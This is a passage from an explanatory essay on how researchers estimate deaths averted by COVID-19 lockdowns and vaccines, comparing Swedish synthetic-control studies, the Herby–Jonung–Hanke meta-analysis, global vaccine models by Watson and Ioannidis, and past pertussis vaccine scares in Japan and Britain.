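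Jonas Herby, a Danish economist and prominent critic of lockdowns, thinks the explanation is how widely the virus had already spread. Families brought it home from Alpine ski resorts, and the risk was highest for those who travelled in the ninth week of the year, when Stockholm has its winter holiday. Herby divided Sweden into four imaginary countries by holiday week and built a synthetic control for each. He found a notable benefit from a lockdown only in the week-9 regions. Elsewhere the estimated benefit was much smaller, and by the end of the summer it had become negative. Since all four had the same policy, he concludes that the estimates reflected the timing of the outbreak rather than the effect of a lockdown.

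This is good evidence that the national estimates depend heavily on Stockholm, but it does not show that a lockdown would have achieved nothing. Even if lockdowns worked equally well everywhere, they would avert more deaths where the virus had spread further. A lockdown that halved deaths would avert 200 per million in a region that would otherwise have had 400, but only 20 in a region that would have had 40. Herby accepts that a lockdown might have reduced deaths in the Stockholm region.

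His statistical objection is harder to answer. Researchers can test a synthetic control by pretending that each comparison country was the one without a lockdown and seeing how large an "effect" the method finds. In Ege and colleagues' study, at least four of the 29 comparison countries showed an effect as large as Sweden's by the end of the period. Counting Sweden, that is at least five out of 30, so a difference that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time or more. Cho's test found a significant effect on infections only after about 100 days, and the other three studies report no such test.

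### Sweden over two years

Later counts make Sweden look better. According to Herby, its total excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was low by European standards and, by most methods, broadly similar to that of the other Nordic countries. The first-wave studies estimate how many deaths a lockdown in March 2020 would have averted by that summer or autumn. The two-year count instead compares Sweden's actual deaths with those expected without a pandemic, and does not estimate the effect of any policy.

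Both can be right, because some people who died in the spring of 2020 might otherwise have died of other causes within the next two years, and a country that avoided infections early might have had more of them in a later wave. When Herby extended his own synthetic control to mid-2021, Sweden's early disadvantage had reversed. That weakens the case that a lockdown would have had lasting benefits, but the comparison becomes less reliable over time, because countries that matched Sweden in early 2020 may have differed from it later in their winter waves or vaccination programmes.

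The two-year figure is evidence against predictions that Sweden would suffer a catastrophe without a lockdown. But Swedes changed their behaviour considerably, so the figure does not show that the virus was mild or that Sweden had no response.

### A meta-analysis of lockdowns

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The best-known one on lockdowns is *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024), first released in January 2022 and revised since. Its main estimate is that European and American lockdowns in spring 2020 cut COVID-19 deaths by 3.2% on average, or about 6,000 deaths in Europe and 4,000 in the United States.

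They searched for difference-in-differences studies of deaths and found 32 among 19,646 search results. They could convert the results of 22 to a common scale. They excluded epidemic models, synthetic controls and studies that looked only at the timing of lockdowns. They had decided in September 2021 to exclude the timing studies but mistakenly left this out of their published plan.

The 3.2% is the estimated difference in deaths between an average lockdown and official advice alone. It comes from eight studies that used the University of Oxford's stringency index, which scores each government's restrictions from 0 to 100. European countries averaged 76 in the first month of lockdowns, and a policy of recommendations alone would have scored 44. One study estimated that each extra point averted 0.2 deaths per million people, so the 32-point difference would have averted about 4,800 deaths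 among 748 million Europeans. The IEA, the free-market think tank that published a book version of the analysis, describes the comparison as being with less strict policies such as Sweden's.

Herby and colleagues weighted each estimate *e* by its precision, which is one divided by its standard error (SE):

weighted average = Σ(*e* ÷ SE) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ SE).

The eight estimates ranged from 35% fewer deaths to 12% more, and their simple average was 8.9% fewer. The weighted average reduction is much smaller because the three studies that found reductions of 16% or more were imprecise and together received 9% of the weight. Weighting by precision reduces the influence of chance but doesn't correct for bias, which can be large even in a precise study.

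The study that found 12% more deaths, by Chisadza, Clance and Gupta, shows how this can happen. Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2022), in *Comments on the "John Hopkins" Meta Study*, pointed out that it compared deaths with the restrictions in force at the same time. Restrictions take weeks to affect deaths, so the study measured governments tightening their rules as deaths rose. When Chernozhukov and colleagues used restrictions from three weeks earlier, stricter rules went with slower growth in deaths. Another of the eight studies also linked stricter rules to more deaths with a delay of up to two weeks, but to fewer deaths with a delay of three weeks.

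Chernozhukov and colleagues said that the Chisadza study carried about 90% of the weight in the first version of the meta-analysis. This criticism seriously undermined the first version, but it matters much less for the published 2024 version, where the study carries 9% of the weight. Removing the study would raise the weighted average from 3.2% to about 4.8%, and the simple average to about 12%.

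A second estimate combines 14 studies of particular measures. Stay-at-home orders reduced deaths by 2.0%, school closures by 5.9%, business closures by 7.5% and mask mandates by 18.7%. Herby and colleagues calculate that the measures together reduced deaths by 10.7%, after allowing for how widely governments used each one. That total treats limits on gatherings, cancelled events and restrictions on movement as harmful, because the few available studies linked them to more deaths. If these three had no effect, the total would be about 18%. Adjusting only the results that look implausible would introduce its own bias, but the difference shows how much the total depends on a handful of studies.

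### The critics and the reply

Epidemiologists criticised the first version in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a preprint looking at the impact of lockdowns*. Ferguson, who led the Imperial modelling, argued that restrictions affect the rate of spread, so researchers should study how fast deaths grow rather than how many there are. As in the two invented regions, that choice can change the answer threefold. He added that removing any one measure might make little difference even if the whole package was highly effective. Flaxman and Samir Bhatt, whose study was left out, objected that the preprint excluded most research based on how diseases spread. Bhatt also noted that many countries locked down before infections had begun to grow exponentially, so no reduction in deaths would have been visible there.

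The economist David Paton was more favourable. He thought excluding models was uncontroversial but excluding synthetic controls was debatable, since some had found larger effects. He also pointed out a bias in the other direction, because the authors had included studies that found large reductions in deaths too soon after an order to have been caused by it.

Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to an IEA report about COVID-19 lockdowns* contains further criticism of the book version. The epidemiologist John Edmunds complained that its quality score favoured studies by social scientists. This is a strange criterion, but it affects only a supplementary estimate, 3.8% in the 2024 version. Nick Davies asked how mask mandates could be nine times as effective as stay-at-home orders. One possible answer is that an order adds little if most people are already at home, but the mask result comes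 from only three studies and is too weak to rely on.

*A Reply to “Comment on ‘A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis’”* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2023) answers a critique by Banholzer and others. The critics objected to defining a lockdown as any policy with at least one compulsory measure, since a mask rule alone would qualify. Herby and his colleagues replied that the definition made no difference because they had studied the average policy in Europe and the United States, which was far stricter. They also defended leaving out models such as Flaxman's, which attribute every change in behaviour to government measures. Both replies are convincing. Banholzer had also asked for strong evidence to support such a strong conclusion, and Herby and his colleagues answered that lockdowns should be held to the same standard. In 2019 the World Health Organization had rated the quality of evidence for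 closing schools and workplaces as "very low".

Their answer on reverse causation is less complete. They argue in the 2024 paper that governments mostly copied their neighbours instead of reacting to their own outbreaks. None of 37 European countries had recorded more than one death per million people on the day its restrictions became strict. That is good evidence about when lockdowns started. But governments kept, tightened or lifted restrictions over the following months while watching their hospitals, and a country with a worse outbreak had reason to stay strict for longer.

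Almost every country imposed some restrictions, so Herby and colleagues concede they cannot rule out that a few compulsory measures were needed to make people cautious. They cite a survey that was under way when Boris Johnson announced the British lockdown. People who answered just after the announcement were more worried about the pandemic than those who answered just before. If mild restrictions were enough to produce this effect, stricter ones would add little, even though having none could have been much worse.

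Simpler comparisons have also found little benefit from stricter policies. In a reply to critics in Boston Review, Macedo and Lee report finding no benefit among 29 European countries, or among American states after adjusting for age, obesity, urbanisation and insurance coverage. Adjustments like these can't account for unmeasured differences, such as how widely the virus had spread before anyone noticed it.

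### The Royal Society's review

In August 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Its review covered six groups of measures, including masks and distancing. The Royal Society's *Packages of non-pharmaceutical interventions with complementary effects unequivocally reduced COVID-19 infections* (2023) said that measures used in combination had been "unequivocally effective" in reducing infections. Individual measures had a positive but limited effect, according to Research Professional News' *Mask-wearing, social distancing and closing borders helped control spread of virus*.

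Hanke, Herby and Jonung responded in National Review (2023) that the Royal Society had assessed society's whole response, while their meta-analysis had assessed only compulsory measures. They said the Royal Society's conclusion exaggerated what mandates achieved. It would be an exaggeration if readers took it as an estimate of the effect of mandates, but it is reasonable as a conclusion about whether reducing contact reduces infections. The reviews also used different outcomes, transmission for the Royal Society and deaths for the meta-analysis.

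Hanke and colleagues disagreed more directly with the Royal Society about masks. They criticised it for relying on 46 observational studies when a review of randomised trials had found little or no benefit from masks. They called that review consistent with their own findings, even though mask mandates had by far the largest effect in their meta-analysis. In their 2024 paper, they acknowledge the conflict and suggest that wearing masks might discourage people from socialising.

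### New Zealand and the United Kingdom

Most of these studies compare European countries or American states where the virus was already spreading widely. New Zealand instead tried to eliminate the virus, using border controls and generally short lockdowns to end outbreaks from March 2020 to December 2021. It let the virus spread only after most people had been vaccinated.

*Improving our pandemic preparedness* (Baker, Broadbent and colleagues, 2025) proposes the United Kingdom as a guide to what would have happened in New Zealand without elimination. Baker and colleagues, public health researchers who favour elimination, report that countries that pursued it had little or no excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, and that New Zealand's restrictions were lighter on average than those of most countries that only tried to slow the virus. Delaying the spread also meant that most New Zealanders were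 exposed to the Omicron variant instead of the deadlier Delta. Baker and colleagues acknowledge serious harms, especially in Auckland, which had a long lockdown in late 2021.

By the end of June 2020, the United Kingdom had recorded about 607 deaths per million people. At the same rate, New Zealand, with five million people, would have had about 3,000 deaths. But this calculation assumes that the two countries differed only in policy. New Zealand is remote, has no land border and receives far fewer travellers. Britain has a rail tunnel to France, and the virus was spreading widely there before the government acted, so copying New Zealand's policy in late March would not have given Britain the same result.

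New Zealand's remoteness delayed the virus and made the border easier to control, which is a reason to doubt that other countries could copy its elimination policy. But remoteness would not have stopped the virus from spreading through Auckland once it arrived, so the policy probably did avert thousands of deaths by keeping infections low until people were vaccinated. Comparing all the countries that chose elimination with those that did not is less informative, because countries were more likely to choose it if they thought they could achieve it.

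Preparedness scores were a poor guide to how well countries would do. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first, the United Kingdom second and New Zealand 35th. Early studies found little evidence that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths, although Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that did find a link between scores and outcomes. The index measured resources such as laboratories and plans, but could not predict how soon a government would use them.

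### Where the comparisons conflict with the models

Flaxman and colleagues' model estimated that 3.1 million deaths were averted in 11 European countries, while the meta-analysis estimated between 6,000 and 23,000 for the whole of Europe. Most of this gap comes from the baseline, because the model compares what happened with a world in which nobody reacted, while the meta-analysis compares it with a policy of recommendations.

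The Swedish studies show how much the baseline matters. They found large benefits from lockdowns without assuming that people would otherwise have carried on as normal. According to Herby, their estimates amount to between 70,000 and 140,000 deaths averted in a population the size of America's. That is 3% to 6% of the 2.2 million American deaths that Report 9 projected with no response. Even studies favourable to lockdowns therefore suggest that people's caution and milder measures together would have averted most of those deaths.

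But a substantial disagreement remains when the baselines are similar. The Swedish studies and the meta-analysis both estimate what a lockdown adds to a policy like Sweden's. The Swedish studies mostly estimate that it reduces deaths by around 40% or more, while the meta-analysis estimates 3% to 11%. Neither uses an epidemic model, so different assumptions about transmission cannot explain the difference. Schulte and colleagues' German model, which accounts for people becoming more careful as hospitals fill up, also shows infections rising far above the actual number without rules.

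These studies' results may differ partly because they covered different places. Herby notes that nine of twelve synthetic-control studies of lockdowns covered Sweden, Italy or New York, all of which had severe early outbreaks. The meta-analysis averages over many places, including some that locked down when they had hardly any infections. A lockdown could avert a large share of deaths in Stockholm in March 2020 but very few in a region the virus had barely reached. The average effect would then be small, and would understate what a lockdown could do for a government whose outbreak was already growing quickly.

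## Estimating deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines

Researchers have firmer evidence about vaccines than about lockdowns because they could randomly assign people to receive a vaccine. Even so, one estimate of the deaths that COVID-19 vaccines averted worldwide by late 2021 is 1.1 million, and another is 19.8 million. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines and how many of them would have died, neither of which any vaccine trial measured.

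### What trials and later studies establish

In a vaccine trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to get the vaccine or a placebo. The two groups should therefore be similar in age, health and caution, so the placebo group shows what would have happened to the vaccinated group without the vaccine. Suppose each group has 20,000 people, and 100 fall ill in the placebo group but only 5 in the vaccine group. The vaccine has cut the risk of illness by 1 − 5/100, or 95%, and this proportional reduction is called its effectiveness.

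A trial of that size provides little evidence about deaths. If 1% of the people who fell ill died, there would be about one death in the placebo group and probably none in the vaccinated group. Most estimates of effectiveness against death therefore come from later studies that compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the general population. *Estimated number of lives directly saved by COVID-19 vaccination programmes* (Meslé, Brown and colleagues, 2024) pooled such studies from Europe and other high-income countries. On average, two doses reduced the risk of dying by 94% when the Alpha variant was dominant, 83% under Delta and 69% under Omicron. A third dose increased the reduction under Omicron to 78%.

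These later comparisons were not randomised. Vaccinated people may be healthier or more careful than unvaccinated people, which makes a vaccine look better than it is. If health services vaccinate the frailest people first, the vaccine can look worse than it is.

Vaccine protection also fades. *An Investigation of the Factors Reducing the Use of Hospital Services* cites an international study of people aged 80 and over, in which the effectiveness of the initial doses against hospitalisation fell from 66.9% to 36.1%. More recent vaccination still helps, as COVID-19 vaccines cut hospitalisations by more than half, according to UCHealth's *New study* (2026).

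Effectiveness is a proportion, so the number of deaths a vaccine averts also depends on how many people would have died without it. If a million people would have suffered 1,000 COVID-19 deaths without a vaccine, one that is 90% effective averts 900. If only ten would have died because the virus barely reached them, the same vaccine averts nine deaths.

The number of deaths averted also depends on timing, because vaccines can't prevent deaths in a wave that has already passed. In the Spanish region of Navarre, coverage rose to 58% during the first half of 2021, but vaccines averted only 6% of the deaths expected without them in those months, according to *Hospitalisations and Deaths Averted by COVID-19 Vaccination in Navarre, Spain, 2021–2022*. The share rose to 72% in the second half of 2021 and 85% in the first half of 2022, then fell to 54%.

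Trials also miss part of the benefit. A vaccine protects recipients directly and others indirectly, because vaccinated people are less likely to catch the virus and pass it on. Trial volunteers are a tiny share of the population, so vaccinating half of them hardly changes how much virus is circulating. Any small indirect benefit also reaches the placebo group, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure it.

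### A model of 2021 without vaccines

The most cited global estimate, from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), includes both kinds of protection. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* used an epidemic model for each of 185 countries and territories, excluding China. The model divides people by age and tracks infections, hospital capacity, vaccinations and fading immunity. For each country, the researchers estimated how R changed over time by matching the model's deaths to the real ones. R here is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune, so it reflects people's contacts and official restrictions but not the protection from vaccines.

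They then ran the model with and without vaccines from 8 December 2020, when the first vaccinations outside a trial took place, to 8 December 2021. They did this once using reported COVID-19 deaths and once using excess mortality, because many countries miss a large share of their COVID-19 deaths.

| Deaths used to fit the model | Deaths in the year without vaccines | Deaths averted | 95% interval |
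|---|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 18.1 million | 14.4 million | 13.7 to 15.9 million |
| Excess deaths | 31.4 million | 19.8 million | 19.1 to 20.4 million |

The choice of data matters most in poor countries. Vaccines averted about 20,000 deaths in low-income countries if estimated from reported deaths, and about 180,000 if estimated from excess deaths. Many of the excess-death figures are themselves estimates that *The Economist* produced for countries without usable records.

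In a third simulation, people received the vaccine, but it did not reduce transmission. By comparing this simulation with the others, Watson and colleagues attributed 15.5 million of the 19.8 million deaths averted (79%) to direct protection and the rest to indirect protection.

In the simulation without vaccines, each country's R followed the same path as in the real world. Governments did not impose extra restrictions or delay reopening, and people did not become more careful, however many died. The researchers said they could not predict how governments and the public would have reacted.

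A hypothetical country illustrates the effect of this assumption. Restrictions hold its R at 1.2 until most people have been vaccinated, and then it reopens and R rises to 3. If two-thirds of people are immune by then, each infected person infects only one other and the epidemic stays level. If a model removes the vaccines but leaves R at 3, infections can triple every few days while the country stays open. A real government without vaccines would probably not have reopened, or would soon have closed everything again.

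Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this choice. They found the largest benefits in countries that vaccinated quickly and then relaxed their restrictions. Benefits were smaller in countries such as New Zealand, which had kept the virus out, because the simulated epidemic without vaccines was small there. The estimate for that year therefore includes little of the benefit New Zealand got from vaccines making it possible to reopen later.

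The estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way in 2021 without vaccines. It doesn't account for any extra precautions they might have taken if the vaccines had failed in trials. The Canadian model has a similar weakness because its simulated people become more careful only when the government tightens the rules.

The model has other limitations. It uses the same relationship between age and fatality in every country, and the researchers had to guess which vaccines many countries had used and in what order people received them. It also could not reproduce the excess deaths in recent waves in Iraq and Sudan, because the simulated virus ran out of people to infect. Either the estimates of excess deaths there were too high, some of those deaths were not due to COVID-19, or the virus was deadlier there than the model assumed.

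### A simpler calculation

Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved*, did without an epidemic model. For each age group they multiplied four numbers:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have been infected without vaccination × infection fatality rate × effectiveness against death.

For the period before Omicron, which they ended in November 2021, the researchers assumed that 20% of vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus and that vaccine effectiveness was 75%. Their fatality rates ranged from 0.0003% for people under 20 to 1.8% for people aged 70 and over living at home and 12% for those in long-term care. For the Omicron period, they assumed that everyone would have been infected, that the virus was a third as deadly and that effectiveness was 50%. They also assumed that vaccination did a fifth as much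 good for people who had already been infected.

COVID-19 vaccines averted an estimated 2.5 million deaths by October 2024, nine in ten of them among people aged 60 and over. Changing one assumption at a time gave estimates from 1.4 to 4.0 million, and changing two at once widened the range to 1.0–6.0 million.

Only about 1.1 million of the 2.5 million deaths averted were before Omicron. This is the figure that should be compared with Watson and colleagues' estimates of 14.4 million and 19.8 million, which are 13 and 18 times as large. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has described the early estimates as "based on 2021 speculations", according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*.

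### Why the two estimates are so far apart

A single age group shows how the gap can arise. Imagine 100 million people in their sixties, of whom 46 million get a vaccine before catching the virus. The fatality rate is 0.5% and effectiveness is 75%. If 20% of the vaccinated people would otherwise have been infected, vaccines avert

46,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.005 × 0.75 = 34,500 deaths.

If 60% would have been infected, the vaccines avert 103,500 deaths. The table shows the effect of three further changes, which are cumulative. All the figures are illustrative, and none of the later rows uses either study's inputs.

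| Assumptions | Deaths averted |
|---|---|
| 20% would have been infected | 34,500 |
| 60% would have been infected | 103,500 |
| Fatality rate of 0.8% instead of 0.5% | 165,600 |
| Effectiveness of 90% instead of 75% | 198,700 |
| Indirect protection adds 21% of the new total | 251,500 |

The last figure is more than seven times the first, although no single change more than tripled the result. Each of these assumptions is defensible for some country in 2021.

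The share infected is the hardest assumption to defend, because it depends on what people would have done without vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues call it very uncertain, and varying it from 10% to 40% moves their estimate of deaths averted before Omicron from about 0.5 million to 2.2 million. Watson and colleagues' simulations imply much more infection, at least in rich countries, where vaccines averted 66 deaths per 10,000 people in the version based on excess deaths. With a fatality rate of 1%, that would take extra infections equal to two-thirds of the population within a year. This is plausible if the virus spread freely, but hard to imagine if people saw it happening and could stay at home.

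The share infected cannot explain the whole gap, however. If we multiply the world's population in each age group by Ioannidis and colleagues' fatality rates for the period before Omicron, we get about 14.8 million deaths, assuming everyone caught the virus once and nobody was vaccinated. Watson and colleagues' higher estimate is that 31.4 million people would have died in a single year without vaccines, so the two studies must also use different fatality rates.

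This disagreement is connected to the dispute over how many people the pandemic killed. Ioannidis and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of the world's population had been infected by mid-November 2021. If those infections were spread evenly across ages, the same fatality rates would imply about 6.5 million deaths by then. That is close to the 5.5 million in the model fitted to reported deaths, but far below the 18 million in the one fitted to excess deaths. If the true toll was well above the reported one, these fatality rates are probably too low. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that estimates of global excess deaths are extremely uncertain.

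They also argue that the earlier model used measurements of effectiveness taken before protection had faded. This probably matters much less in the first year than later. Meslé and colleagues assumed that protection against death falls by 0.25% of its remaining value each week, which would lower it from 94% to 88% after six months. Even their fastest assumed decline, 0.7% a week, would leave 78%.

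Ioannidis and colleagues also underestimate the deaths averted by leaving out indirect protection, since their formula counts only the people who received a vaccine. They probably underestimate them further by assuming that people over 70 were no more likely than people in their thirties to get a vaccine before an infection, because many countries vaccinated older people first. In Colombia, for instance, 81% of people aged 60 and over had been vaccinated by May 2022, compared with 48% of younger adults, according to Savinkina, Weinberger and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Deaths Averted in Adults by COVID-19 Vaccination*. An error about older people has a large effect on the estimate because they account for nearly all the deaths averted.

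Some of their other assumptions may have made the estimate too high. For example, they took fatality rates from studies done before vaccination, but by 2021 doctors had better treatments, such as the steroid dexamethasone.

### Working back from recorded deaths

Researchers can avoid guessing the fatality rate and the share infected if they start from the deaths that occurred. If vaccinated and unvaccinated people face the same exposure to the virus, then

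deaths without vaccines = recorded deaths ÷ (1 − share vaccinated × effectiveness).

With 1,000 recorded deaths, 80% of people vaccinated and 90% effectiveness, the formula gives 1,000 ÷ 0.28, or about 3,570 deaths without vaccines, so the vaccines averted about 2,570.

Meslé and colleagues made a more detailed calculation of this kind for 34 countries and territories in the World Health Organization's European Region, week by week, with separate figures for each age group, dose and variant. They estimated that vaccines directly saved the lives of about 1.6 million adults (range 1.5 to 1.7 million) from December 2020 to March 2023, preventing 59% of the deaths expected without vaccination. About half of those saved were aged 80 or over, and 60% were saved during the Omicron period.

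Savinkina and colleagues applied the formula to adults in 17 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, up to May 2022. After adjusting for unreported deaths, they estimated that vaccines averted 1.18 million deaths. The countries had used many different vaccines, so the researchers also tried low and high values for effectiveness, which gave estimates of 0.61 million and 2.62 million.

The formula is so sensitive because it divides by a number close to zero when coverage and effectiveness are both high. The table shows this for an invented country that has fully vaccinated 95% of its older people and recorded 1,000 deaths among them. Savinkina and colleagues used the same three effectiveness values for two doses in people aged 60 and over.

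| Effectiveness against death | Deaths averted |
|---|---|
| 61.2% | 1,390 |
| 80.1% | 3,180 |
| 93.6% | 8,030 |

The highest effectiveness is about one and a half times the lowest, but the deaths averted are almost six times as many.

The estimates for Europe (1.6 million) and Latin America (1.18 million) add up to about 2.8 million deaths averted, more than the 2.5 million that Ioannidis and colleagues estimated for the whole world over a longer period. Without the adjustment for unreported deaths, the two regions still total nearly 2.5 million, which would leave almost no averted deaths in the United States, India and everywhere else. The global estimate is therefore probably too low, unless the vaccine effectiveness figures used in both regional estimates are too high.

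Meslé and colleagues' European estimates do not support the higher global estimate either. Their earlier study found that vaccines directly saved about 470,000 people aged 60 and over in 33 European countries in the first year of vaccination. For the same year, Watson and colleagues estimated from reported deaths that vaccines averted 4.3 million deaths in the European Region. The Watson estimate covers more countries, all ages and indirect protection, but these differences are unlikely to account for a ninefold gap.

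Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the size of the epidemic each one uses. The formula uses the number of people exposed to the virus in the real 2021, when vaccines, restrictions and caution were all holding infections down. The epidemic model uses the number from a simulated 2021 in which the virus spreads much further. Suppose a million vaccinated people would each have a 1% chance of dying if infected without a vaccine, and the vaccine prevents 90% of those deaths. If 5% of them would have been infected, direct protection saves 450 people. If 50% would have been infected, it saves 4,500. Both studies call their result direct protection, although the epidemic model's result depends on a much larger epidemic.

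### American estimates

Estimates for the United States also vary widely. A CDC-led study combined estimated infections with vaccine uptake and effectiveness. It estimated that vaccines averted 235,000 adult deaths between December 2020 and September 2021, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines may have saved 235,000 lives*. The Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, used a computer model to estimate that vaccines averted more than 3 million deaths over the two years from December 2020, as KJZZ's *Study* (2022) reported. The longer period accounts for some of this thirteenfold difference, but the two calculations also use different assumptions about how many Americans would have caught the virus.

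Later benefits were much smaller. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccination saved more than 5,000 US lives in 7 months* reports that CDC researchers estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that vaccination averted just over 5,000 in-hospital deaths during seven months of 2023 and 2024. By then the virus was less deadly and most people had some immunity from earlier infections or doses, so another dose prevented fewer deaths.

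CIDRAP's *COVID vaccination may have prevented more than 4,000 deaths* describes a 2026 study of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The county recorded 591 COVID-19 deaths between February and September 2021. Local health researchers compared death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated residents aged 12 and over, and assumed that without vaccines both groups would have died at the rate seen in the unvaccinated. They estimated on this basis that vaccination averted 4,307 deaths.

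By the end of that period, 95% of residents aged 65 and over had completed their first course of vaccination. This age group accounts for 3,125 of the deaths averted, so the result depends heavily on the death rate among the small minority of older people who had not been vaccinated. If they wore masks less and saw more people than vaccinated residents did, their death rate overstates what would have happened to everyone else without vaccines. But other people's vaccinations also protected them by reducing the spread of the virus, which makes their death rate understate it.

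There is reason to be cautious about the county's estimate, because it comes to about 1,900 deaths averted per million residents, compared with about 700 per million nationally in the CDC-led study. King County's higher vaccination rate (71%, compared with 51% nationally) explains only part of the difference.

An earlier model of the same county made a different assumption about behaviour. *Mathematical Modeling of Vaccines That Prevent SARS-CoV-2 Transmission* estimated that without vaccines, King County would have had a large wave that peaked in early June 2021 at about 20 deaths a day. Controlling it would have required residents to return to distancing between May and November, with contact at 40% of its pre-pandemic level. In the 2026 study, recorded and averted deaths together average 20 a day for the entire eight months, about the same as the earlier model's peak. The two are not exactly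 comparable, because the earlier model attributed its wave to the Alpha variant, while the later study also covers the spread of Delta. Still, the contrast shows that the estimate depends on how people would have behaved without vaccines. If they would have returned to distancing, the vaccines averted fewer deaths but also spared the county months of restrictions.

### Putting a price on the deaths averted

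Other studies often use estimates of deaths averted as inputs. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, November 2026) calculated whether the vaccines were worth their cost. It put the cost of developing, making and delivering them at $79.4 billion. For the benefits, it took the infections, hospital stays and deaths averted directly from Watson and colleagues' simulations based on excess deaths. Oliver Watson and Gregory Barnsley worked on both studies.

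They valued the benefits in two ways. The first used what people are willing to pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, which came to about $10.5 million per death averted in the United States and less in poorer countries. This gave benefits of $64.3 trillion, about 99% of which came from deaths averted, and a net return of $809 for every dollar spent. The second valued each year of healthy life gained at what health services typically pay for one, and gave a net return of about $60 per dollar after discounting future years.

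The returns depend almost entirely on the number of deaths averted, which Ioannidis and colleagues estimated at 1.1 million for the period before Omicron. If we used that number and the other benefits fell in proportion, every benefit would be about one-eighteenth as large, and the net returns would be roughly $44 and $2 per dollar.

The years of life gained are also disputed. Benjamin and colleagues estimated 353 million, or about 18 for each death averted. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that people who die of COVID-19 would otherwise have lived only half as many more years as others their age, because many are already ill. They estimated about six years for each death averted. Using that figure as well would reduce the lower return to roughly $1. The vaccines would still have paid for themselves in their first year, but the case for them would be far weaker than at $809.

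Benjamin and colleagues call their estimates conservative, partly because they exclude benefits after the first year, which is a fair reason. Another reason they give is that they exclude the economic gains from lifting restrictions. But their simulations without vaccines keep the reopening that followed vaccination, so preventing the deaths it would have caused already counts as a benefit. If governments had kept their restrictions instead, there would have been fewer deaths to avert but larger economic losses. A government would presumably have chosen this only if it considered those losses less harmful than the deaths from reopening, so the full benefit of the vaccines could be smaller than the study's figure.

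The paper is good evidence that vaccines were a sound investment under a wide range of assumptions, but not independent evidence that they averted 19.8 million deaths, because it uses that figure as an input.

### What the intervals leave out

Watson and colleagues' 95% credible interval, 19.1 to 20.4 million, extends only about 3% either side of the central estimate. If the model is right, this interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. To calculate it, the researchers drew 100 sets of plausible values for R and vaccine effectiveness in each country and ran the model with each set. Every run without vaccines assumed that R would have followed its real path, so the interval does not include uncertainty about that assumption.

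Adding up countries narrows the interval further. Suppose 185 countries of equal size each have an estimate that could be 20% too high or too low, independently of the others. Most of these errors cancel out, so the total is uncertain by only 20% ÷ √185, or about 1.5%. But an error that all the countries share does not cancel out. If the assumption about behaviour makes every country's figure 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high. Errors cancel out less in estimates for smaller areas. *Estimating Population Immunity and Impact of COVID-19 Vaccination* puts the hospitalisations averted in Washington State and Oregon at 445,000, with an interval of about 25% either side, and it too assumes no other changes in behaviour.

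The global study's own results are evidence that the intervals are too narrow. The interval based on reported deaths ends at 15.9 million deaths averted, and the one based on excess deaths starts at 19.1 million, so changing the death data moved the estimate well outside the first interval.

Wider ranges do not solve the problem if they reflect the wrong uncertainties. Benjamin and colleagues ran a second analysis that put the net return between $309 and $1,559 per dollar. It allowed for uncertainty about the value of a life, among other things, but reused the same 100 simulations for each country. Ioannidis and colleagues took the better approach of varying the share of people who would have been infected, although the values they tried were guesses. The same question applies to estimates for other vaccines, including the estimated 154 million deaths averted since 1974 in *Contribution of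 vaccination to improved survival and health*.

Watson and colleagues could have represented this uncertainty by running their model under several scenarios for 2021. In one, R would change as it really did. In another, each country would keep the restrictions it had before vaccination. In a third, people would see less of each other as deaths rose, like the simulated Germans who became more careful as intensive care units filled up. The differences between those results would show the uncertainty in the 19.8 million estimate better than the interval around any one of them.

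## What happens when vaccination falls

Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines averted differ so much because nobody has seen 2021 without them. For some older vaccines, we have seen part of what happens without them because many people stopped using them.

### What stopping a measure can show

When a disease declines after a country introduces a vaccine, better nutrition, housing or medical care might explain the decline. But these conditions rarely get worse just as vaccination falls, so they cannot easily explain a rise in cases. If cases fall again once vaccination recovers, the evidence that the vaccine prevents disease is stronger still, because any other cause of the rise would have to begin and end when the drop in vaccination did.

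But a country that stops vaccinating differs from one that never started. Doctors can save more patients than they could decades earlier, so the returning disease kills a smaller share of those who catch it. Many older children are still immune from earlier vaccination, which limits the first outbreaks. If a country that has long vaccinated 80% of its babies vaccinates only 30% for three years, the unvaccinated share of children under 15 rises only from 20% to 30%. The return can be worse in other ways, since adults who missed the vaccine may also have missed the childhood infection that would once have made them immune.

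People also stop for a reason, often a safety scare, and the publicity may make doctors more likely to report cases.

### Whooping cough in Japan and Britain

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection that is most dangerous to young infants. Japan introduced a vaccine in 1947 and had brought the disease under control by the early 1970s. In 1975 the government suspended vaccination after two infants died soon after receiving the vaccine. Vaccination resumed within months, but only for children aged two and over, and many parents did not take their children to be vaccinated. Britain kept its programme running, but uptake collapsed after doctors reported a possible link between the vaccine and brain damage. Later research did not establish that link.

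| | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before the scare | About 80% | About 80% |
| Lowest coverage | About 10% (1976) | About 30% (1978) |
| Outbreak | 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979 | More than 100,000 cases and 36 deaths in the late 1970s |
| Recovery | New vaccine from 1981, then fewer cases | Coverage back to 92% by 1992, with fewer cases |

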